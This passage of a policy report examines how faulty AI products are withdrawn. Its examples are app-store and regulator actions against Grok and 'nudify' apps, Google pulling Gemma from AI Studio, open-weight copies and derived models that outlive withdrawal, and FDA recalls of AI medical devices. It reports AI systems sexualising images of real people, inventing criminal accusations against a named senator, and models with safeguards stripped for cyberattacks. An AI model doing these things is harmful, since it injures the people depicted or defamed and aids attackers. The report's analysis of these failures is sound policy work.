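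xAI's other changes that winter are harder to date. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of new limits, some of which users could easily bypass. X and xAI said they had added safeguards against undressing people, but independent tests still found problems, particularly on Grok's own website and app.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. A national block reaches further than a delisting because it can also cut off the website and apps already installed on phones. People can often get around it with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

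European regulators took longer. When the senators wrote their letter, CyberScoop reported that the EU and Britain were taking steps towards investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA on 26 January. Both can impose large fines, but opening a case does not take a product offline.

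### The "nudify" apps

Grok was one of many products in the stores that could undress people in images. The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. It published the results on 27 January 2026 in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Some of the apps had age ratings that allowed children to download them. One, DreamFace, was available to children from the age of nine in Apple's store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.

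The investigators and CNBC contacted Apple, which said by the following Monday that it had removed 28 of the "nudify" apps, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps*. The investigators counted only 24 removals. Apple later restored two apps after their developers revised them, and Google suspended several, according to Particle News' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*.

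Apple acted within about a week of receiving a list of the apps, but detecting them had taken far longer. By then they had been downloaded an estimated 705 million times, and removing them from the stores would not remove them from people's phones. The total includes downloads for any use, so it is a poor measure of how many people used the apps to digitally undress someone, but it does show how widely the apps had spread before the stores acted.

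In April the investigators repeated their searches and found more apps. Typing "AI NS" into Apple's store brought up a suggested search for a tool that makes sexual videos from images. Apple removed 15 of the apps in the new report and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The stores were also running advertisements for similar apps, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

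If outsiders could find these apps with obvious search terms, Apple and Google could have done so too. A store that relies on outside lists will miss apps that appear later, especially if a developer can submit much the same product under a new name.

Apple removed dozens of small apps but kept Grok. Treating Grok differently is defensible because it also answers questions and writes code, and removing it would have affected many people who never misused it. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any large chatbot, whatever its image editor did. Apple could have asked xAI to switch off image editing until it was safe, without affecting the rest of the app.

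### Gemma and removal from one channel

In autumn 2025, Google removed its Gemma models from a single channel, AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models. Google also publishes Gemma's weights. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her, and published a letter to Google's chief executive on 31 October. Google announced the removal within hours, according to Whitwam's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (2025).

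Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use Google had never intended (Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*). Developers could still use the model through the API.

Closing the channel that ordinary people used to reach Gemma was a very fast response, and a sensible one if the main danger was that they would believe what it made up. But it did not change the model, and the next day a developer could still build a public chatbot on Gemma that made the same false claim.

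On 19 November Blackburn wrote again that the removal did not deal with the underlying problem, and that people had downloaded the model more than 200 million times (Office of Senator Blackburn (2025)). Google could not withdraw the downloaded copies. It had replied that all large language models sometimes produce such falsehoods. That is true, but a company can still train a model not to accuse named people of crimes without a source.

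### Suspension by a large customer

A customer can also stop using a model, whether or not others do. Governments are unusually important customers because they buy for many agencies at once and because other buyers may take their choices as a sign that a product is safe.

In early 2026, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen argued in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that US federal agencies should suspend their use of Grok. The government was still using it during the image-editing scandal, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced plans to bring it into the Pentagon's networks. Branch wrote that under existing federal guidance, agencies should keep assessing the AI they use and stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce its risks, so a suspension would need no new law. In Branch's view, agencies could pause their use during a safety review without punishing xAI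 or first deciding that it had broken the law.

Branch added that the failure was foreseeable. More than 30 organisations had warned the White House about Grok months earlier, and Elon Musk had publicly invited users to post its most "unhinged" sexual content. Branch answered the objection that every language model has faults by saying that agencies must judge each product on its own record.

The legal argument is stronger than the technical one. Federal agencies may use Grok with a different prompt, different safeguards and no image editor, so the fault on X does not prove that their version was dangerous. But it casts doubt on how carefully xAI tests its products, and a buyer can reasonably ask for evidence about its own version before continuing. That review would be quicker and narrower than a general inquiry into Grok.

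Governments had already acted against DeepSeek on less specific evidence. Christakis and Raj list bans on government devices in Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada and several European countries, as well as at US bodies including NASA and the Department of Defense. These governments feared that Chinese intelligence services could access the data, and acted without proof that this had happened.

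When a customer suspends its use of a product, this protects only its staff and the people they serve. The public can still use the product. The suspension's wider effect depends on how much the developer needs the contract and whether other customers suspend use too.

### How much leverage a store has

A store can remove an app within hours of deciding to, but reaching that decision takes longer. Apple began to address Grok only after complaints and press coverage, and the nudify apps stayed on sale until outsiders compiled lists of them.

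Stores also review apps, which are only loosely connected to model versions. Apple can test the Grok app when it approves an update, but xAI can change the model on its servers the next day without submitting anything for review. In other cases, many apps may use the same faulty model through an API. A store would have to find and remove each app, while the model's developer could fix the model for all of them at once.

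A store could reduce the first problem by asking developers of large chatbots to report changes to the model, and by repeating its tests at unannounced times. Repeating the tests would not be difficult for image editing, since Apple's staff could submit the same test photographs every week and check whether the app still refused to undress the people in them.

The stores' commercial interest in keeping an app varies. They take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, according to Android Authority. The nudify apps in the January report had earned an estimated $117 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' share was at most about $35 million. That is very little for companies of this size, so careless review probably explains the apps' presence better than greed does. A popular chatbot brings in much more, and removing it may anger its users.

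Google has a further conflict of interest because its own Gemini competes with Grok, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. People would question whether it removed a rival's app for safety reasons, and could suspect that it kept one to avoid that accusation or to earn the commission. Either decision would be easier to trust if Google published the rule it applied, the test results and the conditions for reinstating an app.

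## Copies that remain after a withdrawal

Google could not withdraw the copies of Gemma that people had downloaded, and every developer who publishes a model's weights has the same problem. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o in April 2025 because the weights were on its own servers. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and points out that OpenAI could not have reversed the second release.

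### Why a rollback fails

Downloaded weights run without contact with the developer. If the developer publishes a repaired version, the old files stay as they are until their owner replaces them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

Safeguards are also easier to remove. A user can run the weights without any filter. Training can teach the model itself to refuse some requests, but more training can undo this. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot see how people use these copies, so it cannot run the kind of automated monitoring that caught OpenAI's faulty o4-mini update.

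In the first section's example, 5% of use continued on remaining copies, and the total number of harmful outputs doubled after 100 days. If 60% of use continued on downloaded copies, the total would double within nine days.

People also make new models from published weights. *Fine-tuning* trains the weights further on new examples. An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights used with the original model. *Quantization* stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and *merging* combines the weights of several models. Each method produces a derived model, from which other people can derive more.

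### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 with funding from another company, Stability AI. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it down at once. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 December that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, had asked download sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion.

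Eight months after Fortune's report, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed it from the site on 29 August 2024, 253 days after the report.

Runway's reasons for removing the model are unclear. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available. Hugging Face said it did not remove the model.

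The day after the removal, LAION announced a cleaned dataset that left out more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images. This could help future models but did not change existing ones. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

Many copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained after Runway took down its Hugging Face page. Civitai, another model host, kept the model and hundreds of others derived from it. It told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data Runway had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Other users uploaded the model to Hugging Face again, and one page there, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is labeled an "archival re-upload" of the original. In July 2025 a user called aki0327 complained on the Hugging Face forum that the original page was missing, and received a link to a copy with the same content.

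These copies became very popular. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) ranked models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 2.8% of downloads, and two pages with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in their names came second and fifth, with 2.4% and 1.1%. Both pages must have been re-uploads, because Runway's page dated from 2022.

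Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because some programs fetch a model automatically. Runway's removal broke programs that relied on the old address, and some people may have given up. But anyone who searched for the model could find a copy on the same site.

### How far derived models spread

A recall normally starts with a list of the affected products. For an open model, that list would have to include derived models that may share the fault.

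Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, counted 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025, and 540,838 of them had another model listed as their parent. Four-fifths of the model families had five members or fewer, but 117 had more than 1,000. The largest, with 32,554 members, descended from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The longest line of descent had 40 steps.

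The true numbers are higher, because many developers do not name the model theirs was derived from. The researchers checked 378 popular text models by hand and found 79 derived models with undeclared parents, about a third of the derived models in the sample. If the same share is missing from the largest family, it has about 47,000 members. Records may be even worse for less popular models.

Deleting a model can make its descendants, the models built on it, harder to find. In an average week, 127 models with descendants disappeared from the site, leaving 528 descendants untraceable. A developer who withdraws a faulty model should therefore first save a list of its known descendants.

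Not every model derived from a withdrawn one will have its fault, so each needs its own test. Chen and colleagues tested 105 pairs of parent and derived models for invented facts and for vulnerability to two kinds of manipulation. Adapters and similar light fine-tuning generally preserved the parent's level of risk, while standard fine-tuning increased it. Heavy quantization also tended to increase both invented facts and vulnerability to manipulation. Merged models tended to resemble their best or worst parent instead of falling in between.

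A warning on the original model's page may not reach people who use a derived one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied a similar problem with licences that forbid harmful uses. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with such restrictions. The share that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, or roughly:

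share with a visible restriction = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

This gives about 20% after three steps and 7% after five. By the seventh step, the public records for at least 80% of models were too incomplete or ambiguous to determine which restrictions applied, although the restrictions might still be legally binding.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a similar loss of information. On average, a derived model's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. In 15% of cases the licence had changed, most often to a more permissive one.

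Developers of derived models might keep safety warnings more often than licence restrictions, since they have less reason to drop the warnings. But a warning issued after a derived model is published will appear on that model's page only if its developer adds it.

### Substitutes for a recall

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can publish an *advisory* that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Scanning tools then check whether a program uses an affected version. This works because programs usually list the packages they depend on in a form that other software can read.

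Chen and colleagues found that 8% of the models on Hugging Face had received a substantive update, but only 0.1% used the field that points to a newer version. Updating a parent model does not repair the models derived from it, because their developers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights. Advisories work best when the fault harms the person running the model. A hospital wants to know that its program misses tumours, but someone who uses an image generator to make abuse images will ignore a warning.

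Model hosts can search for copies by *file fingerprint*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, so a host could find and remove every exact copy on its site, even if it had been renamed. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* contains a 4.27-gigabyte file and a 2.13-gigabyte version that stores the weights less precisely. If the larger file is identical to Runway's, as PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* says, searching for the fingerprint of Runway's file would find it but miss the smaller one, which makes much the same images.

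Researchers are working on ways to recognise altered copies. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for inferring which model descends from which, but its tests used five families of only seven to nine models each. Even a perfect search would not find copies on private computers or on other hosts.

A host must also be willing to remove the models it finds. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose developer had removed its safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that similar models, some from the same developer, were still on the site in November. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and not the others. Its policy bans models designed for such attacks, but a model without safeguards can also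 have legitimate uses, so it is hard to tell which models the policy bans.

The law can also place duties on whoever modifies or deploys a model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as its manufacturer under EU product liability law, and so may be liable for defects. They recommend keeping the original version so that investigators can run the same tests on it and the modified version to see which company introduced the fault. They also propose a database of models and modifications, which could supply many of the missing records of which models derive from which.

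These duties give a business a strong reason to stop using a faulty model even if it could keep its copy. They have little effect on anonymous developers, people who run models at home or companies outside the EU. An order to delete a model is similarly limited because it binds only those it names.

A company can also keep an *inventory* of every model it uses, recording each model's source, fingerprint and known parents, and the products that depend on it. When an advisory appears, staff can find the affected systems in minutes. The inventory will miss models that employees downloaded without telling anyone, models inside a supplier's product and derived models with undeclared parents.

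Chen and colleagues also advise developers to keep local copies of important base models in case the originals are suddenly deleted. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a company may still have a harmful version after its withdrawal. Whoever maintains the inventory should therefore mark withdrawn models and block their use.

### Stricter tests or open access

Developers canntake back published weights, so some researchers want stricter tests before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that being unable to recall weights makes every precaution before release more important. It cites OpenAI's own tests, in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risks.

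Ordinary safety tests cover the model as its developer releases it, but users can change an open model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case tests, in which the developer fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes and measures what it can then do. Current safeguards usually fail against the full range of changes that users can make.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also removed many harmless documents. However, Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss.

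Supporters of open access reply that publishing weights lets many more people find and fix faults. For example, outside researchers could study DeepSeek-R1 directly without the company's permission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers benefit too, since they often adopt safety methods first developed on open models.

Open models also make users less dependent on one supplier. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, helped contain the 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The United States was considering a ban on open weights at the time. One incident cannot settle whether to ban them, but a defender has good reason to want a model that no supplier can switch off. People who missed GPT-4o in August 2025 could have kept using it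 if OpenAI had published its weights.

Openness speeds up the search for faults but does not ensure that people adopt the fixes. Stability AI said its later image generators used filtered training data and had stronger safeguards, yet people kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 in large numbers.

Openness is easiest to defend when a fault harms the model's own users, because they have a reason to install a fix. The case for strict tests is strongest when the risk is deliberate misuse, since the people most likely to cause harm will keep the dangerous version. Even then, one developer's tests offer limited protection if another soon publishes a similar model without testing it as strictly.

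Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, watch for unexpected problems and publish the weights later. During the first stage, the developer could still roll the model back, and outside researchers would have time to report faults. But this stage would not show what people could do by changing the weights, so the developer would still need to run worst-case tests before publishing them.

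## Recalls of medical software

A company that sells medical software in the United States usually has a list of the hospitals that use it, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights may not know who has them. Federal rules set out how to repair or remove faulty copies of medical software. The FDA oversees these recalls but nearly always leaves it to the company to start one.

### Which software is a medical device

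Under US law, with some exceptions, a program is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Such a program is called *software as a medical device* if it isn't part of a physical device. The chest X-ray program from the first section is an example. Other medical software runs inside hardware, such as the program in an insulin pump that calculates each dose. The company may be able to correct a faulty pump by changing only the program.

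Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Clearance does not usually require a trial on patients. The FDA has cleared at least 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside device law because their makers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people ask them about symptoms. If a chatbot tells someone to ignore the signs of a heart attack, the FDA will therefore usually have no recall to oversee, and the company will decide whether to roll the model back. If a company sold the same model as a tool for detecting skin cancer, that product could count as a device. Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors,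 provided it does not analyse medical images and the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice.

### From discovery to termination

Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray program learns that version 4 misses some collapsed lungs and decides to send its American customers a repair. It can start the recall without the FDA's permission. If the repair is meant to reduce a health risk, the company must report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The same deadline applies if the repair is meant to remedy a violation of device law that may endanger health.

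The company also writes a recall strategy that sets out whom it will notify, how, and whether the public needs a warning. It then tells users what is wrong and what to do. For example, it might ask a hospital to install an update, switch the program off, or check the program's results by hand until an update arrives.

FDA staff assign each recall to a class according to how dangerous they judge the fault to be. Class I recalls are the most serious, which is confusing because the FDA also uses "class I" for the least risky devices.

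| Recall class | Likely harm | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 | Average time from start to termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 350 (9%) | 632 business days |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 3,468 (88%) | 479 business days |
| III | Harm unlikely | 116 (3%) | 396 business days |

These averages cover only recalls that the FDA had terminated, including 98 of the 350 class I recalls, so the true averages are longer.

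In 2024, the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify a class I recall, a long time to wait for an official warning about a device that could kill someone. That November, the agency began issuing early alerts about some potentially high-risk devices before classifying the recall. One alert came three business days after the company had started its recall.

The company may then check whether hospitals received the notice and acted on it, though the rules do not require these "effectiveness checks" for every recall. The FDA also asks for regular status reports that include the number of customers who have responded, and the agency or a contractor can call or visit hospitals to check directly.

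When the company believes it has finished, it asks the FDA to terminate the recall. Termination means the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the device, but a hospital that never answered the notice could still be running version 4.

The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of the company completing it, but GAO found that 74% took longer. Officials said they were short of staff and had put termination on the "back burner" to concentrate on new and class I recalls. They also often skipped reading status reports and visiting hospitals. The agency had begun hiring three more people for this work, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring.

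Terminating a recall late does little harm if every hospital has already installed the repair, although it may discourage doctors from using a device that now works. Skipping the visits and status reports is more worrying, because the FDA would use them to discover that faulty copies were still running.

Officials also blamed the number of recalls, but that number had grown by only 12%. Companies started 3,510 recalls from 2005 through 2009, according to an earlier GAO report, and 3,934 in the more recent five-year period. Devices have become more complex since the earlier period, so each recall may take more work.

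### The FDA's power to order a recall

Since 1990, the FDA has been able to order recalls of medical devices. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It can then order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The company can have a hearing after the order takes effect, as a doctor can after an emergency suspension. The FDA can then either extend the order to a full recall or cancel it.

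The agency has used this power four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The last time was in 1992.

In the five years that GAO examined, companies identified the problem themselves in 96% of recalls. The FDA identified it in nearly all the others, and the companies then recalled the devices voluntarily. The agency had to formally request a recall only once. It had sent that company a warning letter about unapproved diagnostic devices in November 2022, and the recall began in August 2023.

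The FDA's power to order recalls may work partly as a threat, since a company has good reason to act before the agency forces it to. But the FDA has not used the power for more than 30 years, so companies may not fear it much. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that the agency received hundreds of complaints about Philips Respironics breathing machines over a long period but did not order a recall. The company recalled the machines itself in 2021.

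The FDA can also recommend changes to how a company carries out a voluntary recall, but cannot impose them. In one case GAO described, the FDA thought a company should remove a device, but the company proposed new instructions instead. It agreed to the removal only after emails and several teleconferences. The FDA could take control by making a recall compulsory, but officials said the procedure takes too much time and too many staff. GAO recommended that the health department assess whether the FDA needs more authority, and the department said it would consider this. The FDA can also go to court, where a case may end in a consent decree.

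Before a recall can begin, someone has to notice the fault. The FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports of adverse events each year, and its inspectors sometimes find problems that a company has not reported. In 2023 an inspector discovered that a manufacturer's warming blankets had burned patients. A burn is easy to connect with a blanket, but if an AI program misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody may suspect the program until the patient returns months later.

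### The recall of Caption AI

Caption AI estimates the heart's ejection fraction from ultrasound video. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and it helps doctors assess heart disease. In May 2021 the software's maker, Caption Health, recalled version 1.2.0 because it could include the wrong video frames in its calculations, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021). The FDA (2020) had cleared the software ten months earlier.

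The wrong frames could produce both a false ejection fraction and a false image quality score. At least in a later version, the software uses the quality score to show doctors how far its estimate may be from the true value, so a false score could make a bad estimate look reliable.

Caption Health telephoned its customers on 19 May and emailed them the next day. It advised them to review every ejection fraction carefully until they received an update, and promised further details by 24 May. The recall covered 15 systems in Arizona, Delaware, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The FDA did not publish the number of hospitals. It classified the recall as class II and listed software design as the cause.

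The stopgap took a day or two to reach all 15 systems, about as fast as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's prompt. But it left the faulty version running and relied on doctors to catch its mistakes. Reviewing every estimate by hand also removes much of the software's benefit.

The FDA terminated the recall on 31 January 2023, 622 days after it began. That is roughly 420 business days, slightly less than the class II average. The hospitals may have received the update long before then, but the public record doesn't include the date. That date would be far more useful than the termination date for measuring the harm.

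The recall of RayStation, a program for planning radiation treatment, took even longer to appear in the public record. One of the program's functions uses deep learning to outline organs and tumours on a scan. If users then expanded or combined these outlines using certain tools, the results were wrong, and a doctor could have approved an unsuitable treatment plan. The company, RaySearch, emailed customers a workaround on 22 January 2021 and fixed the fault in the next version, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2023). The recall covered five systems in the United States.

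The FDA posted the RayStation recall on 29 June 2023, 29 months after the email, and terminated it four days later. RaySearch may have reported it late, or the FDA may have been slow to process it. Either way, a hospital considering buying the program in 2022 would not have found this recall in the FDA's database.

### Early recalls and missing clinical tests

Two research teams have studied how often companies recall AI medical devices and whether prior testing affects the recall rate. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 of these devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024.

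The team found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recall events. It counted each combination of a device and a recall number as one event, so a recall of three devices counted as three events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events.

Of the 182 recall events for AI devices, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate that an earlier study reported for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that many faults were already present when the FDA cleared the devices.

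By the end of the study, 59.3% of the events were still unresolved, meaning that the FDA had not terminated the recall, and 20 had been open for more than three years. According to GAO, the FDA had not terminated 64% of all device recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, so AI devices do not stand out. Some of the 20 oldest cases may involve faults that nobody had repaired, but others may only have been waiting for an official to close the file.

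Lee and colleagues also compared devices with and without clinical validation. They counted a device as validated if the FDA's public summary reported a test on patient data or in a trial. Unvalidated devices had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if 3% of validated devices were recalled, about 8% of unvalidated devices would be.

Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the 510(k) process does not require them, and called this one of the most important drivers of the recalls. He may be right, but the study cannot prove it, because companies that test carefully may also write better software and would then have fewer recalls even if the tests found nothing.

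The largest difference was by type of company, with devices from publicly traded companies having 5.9 times the odds of a recall (interval 2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggested that investors may press public companies to launch products too quickly. Public companies also tend to have more customers, which makes a fault more likely to be found, and larger legal departments, which may be more willing to report it. A low recall rate at a small company could mean that its software is good or that few people have used it.

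The study left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. If a company fixed a dangerous fault in a routine update without telling anyone, the device would count as fault-free. The number of harmful versions is therefore probably higher than the number of recalls suggests. If private companies make such unannounced fixes more often than public ones, the gap between them is also smaller than it looks.

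A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The recall records are public, though, and another team has since analysed many of the same devices.

### Devices that combine software and hardware

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices from FDA authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. It took its sample from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and added reports of problems from the FDA and safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

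The raw figures fit what Lee and colleagues found. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those with missing information about a study.

The gap was much smaller in the team's statistical model, which accounts for other differences between devices and shrinks weak effects towards zero. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the model put the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). Both ranges are wide. Missing information raised the hazard of a recall, meaning its rate at any given time, by an estimated 39%, but the uncertainty range included no increase. The team counted a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly lenient test.

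Ren and colleagues provide only modest support for the earlier result because both teams started from the FDA's list of AI devices. Their samples overlap heavily, so a chance pattern in one would probably appear in the other.

The study's clearest finding was that companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of standalone programs. In its statistical model, the combined products had 4.45 times the hazard of a recall, and the low end of the range was nearly double. Hardware adds ways for a product to fail. In October 2025, for instance, DermaSensor recalled a device that helps doctors examine suspicious skin lesions. According to RegDataLab (2025), the fault affected 9 of 343 units, which suggests that it was in those particular units rather than in the software they all shared.

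This does not mean that standalone software is six times safer. A company can correct a standalone program with an ordinary update, and if it does not call the update a recall, the repair will be missing from this study too.

Reported problems with how people used a device were also associated with recalls. Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports, compared with 31 of the other 872. The model's estimate was again very uncertain. Problems with use can arise when a hospital uses a program on patients or in settings unlike those in its tests.

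A new version may not solve a problem of this kind. In April 2022 the FDA instead wrote to health care providers about AI programs that look for blocked arteries in the brain. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, reminded them what the programs were for and warned that performance in practice might not match the results submitted before clearance. Such a letter is quick and inexpensive, but it only works if the right doctors read it.

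### What causes the recalls

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 1997 and March 2024, using 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices for comparison.

Software design caused 42% of the AI recalls, compared with 7% of the others. Software design and device design together caused half of the AI recalls, and companies were still investigating another 23%. Companies mostly determine these causes themselves and the FDA checks their reasoning, so a company may sometimes choose a broad category such as "software design" for a more specific failure.

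Only 7% of the AI recalls had a cause related to a change, such as an altered design or a failure to control changes to the software, compared with 5% of recalls for all 510(k) devices. This limits the use of rollback, because a fault in the original design is probably also in any previous version. Some of the recalls in the "software design" category may have involved faults introduced by an update, so rollback could help in more than 7% of cases, but it is unlikely to help in most.

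| Study | AI devices | Recalls found | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 devices, 182 events | More recalls without clinical validation, many within a year |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | More recalls of products that include hardware |
| Chen, Teng and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design the most common cause |

Together, the studies suggest that most AI devices have not been formally recalled, and that many of those recalled were faulty from the start. The most common reason for a recall in Lee's study was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which is what one would expect from badly designed software.

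Lee and colleagues proposed requiring tests on patients before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the company supplies further data. Dai suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the company had published no evidence that the device worked. This would remove neglected products from the market, but too late to prevent many faults, since more than two-fifths of the recall events occurred in the first year. Tests before clearance would catch more of these faults but would also delay devices that work.

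### Updates approved in advance

A company that changes a cleared program may need a new clearance before it can release the change. The FDA (2026) reminded one company of this in a clearance letter in March and referred it to separate guidance on software. A company can also submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release those changes without applying for a new clearance each time.

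Caption Health applied for such a plan in September 2022, while the recall of version 1.2.0 was still open. The FDA approved it on 24 February 2023, 24 days after terminating the recall. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes four permitted kinds of change: training the model on more data, adding new ultrasound views, improving how the software implements its main algorithms, and making it run faster.

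Each new version must pass tests on data that the company did not use for training. For instance, the typical difference between the software's estimates and experts' estimates must be no more than 9.2 percentage points. The company may use a test dataset only a limited number of times for the same purpose, because otherwise it could gradually adjust the software to suit that dataset.

The existing version had a typical error of 7.2 points. An update could be noticeably less accurate than the version it replaced and still meet this criterion. Other criteria in the plan may prevent this, but the example shows why a company might want to undo an update it was allowed to release.

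The plan does little to make that easier. Returning to an earlier version is not one of the four permitted changes. When Caption Health releases an update, it asks every customer to install it and follows up until they do, so that only one version will be in use across the country. This is a good way to remove old copies with known faults, but if the new version is faulty, nearly every customer will have it.

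Going back to a version the FDA has already cleared might not require a new clearance, but if the purpose was to remove a health risk, it would normally count as a correction, and the company would have to report it within 10 working days. The plan is more useful for releasing a new version, because the company could retrain the model on the cases it got wrong and release it without waiting for the FDA. Retraining and testing would probably take longer than reinstalling the old version.

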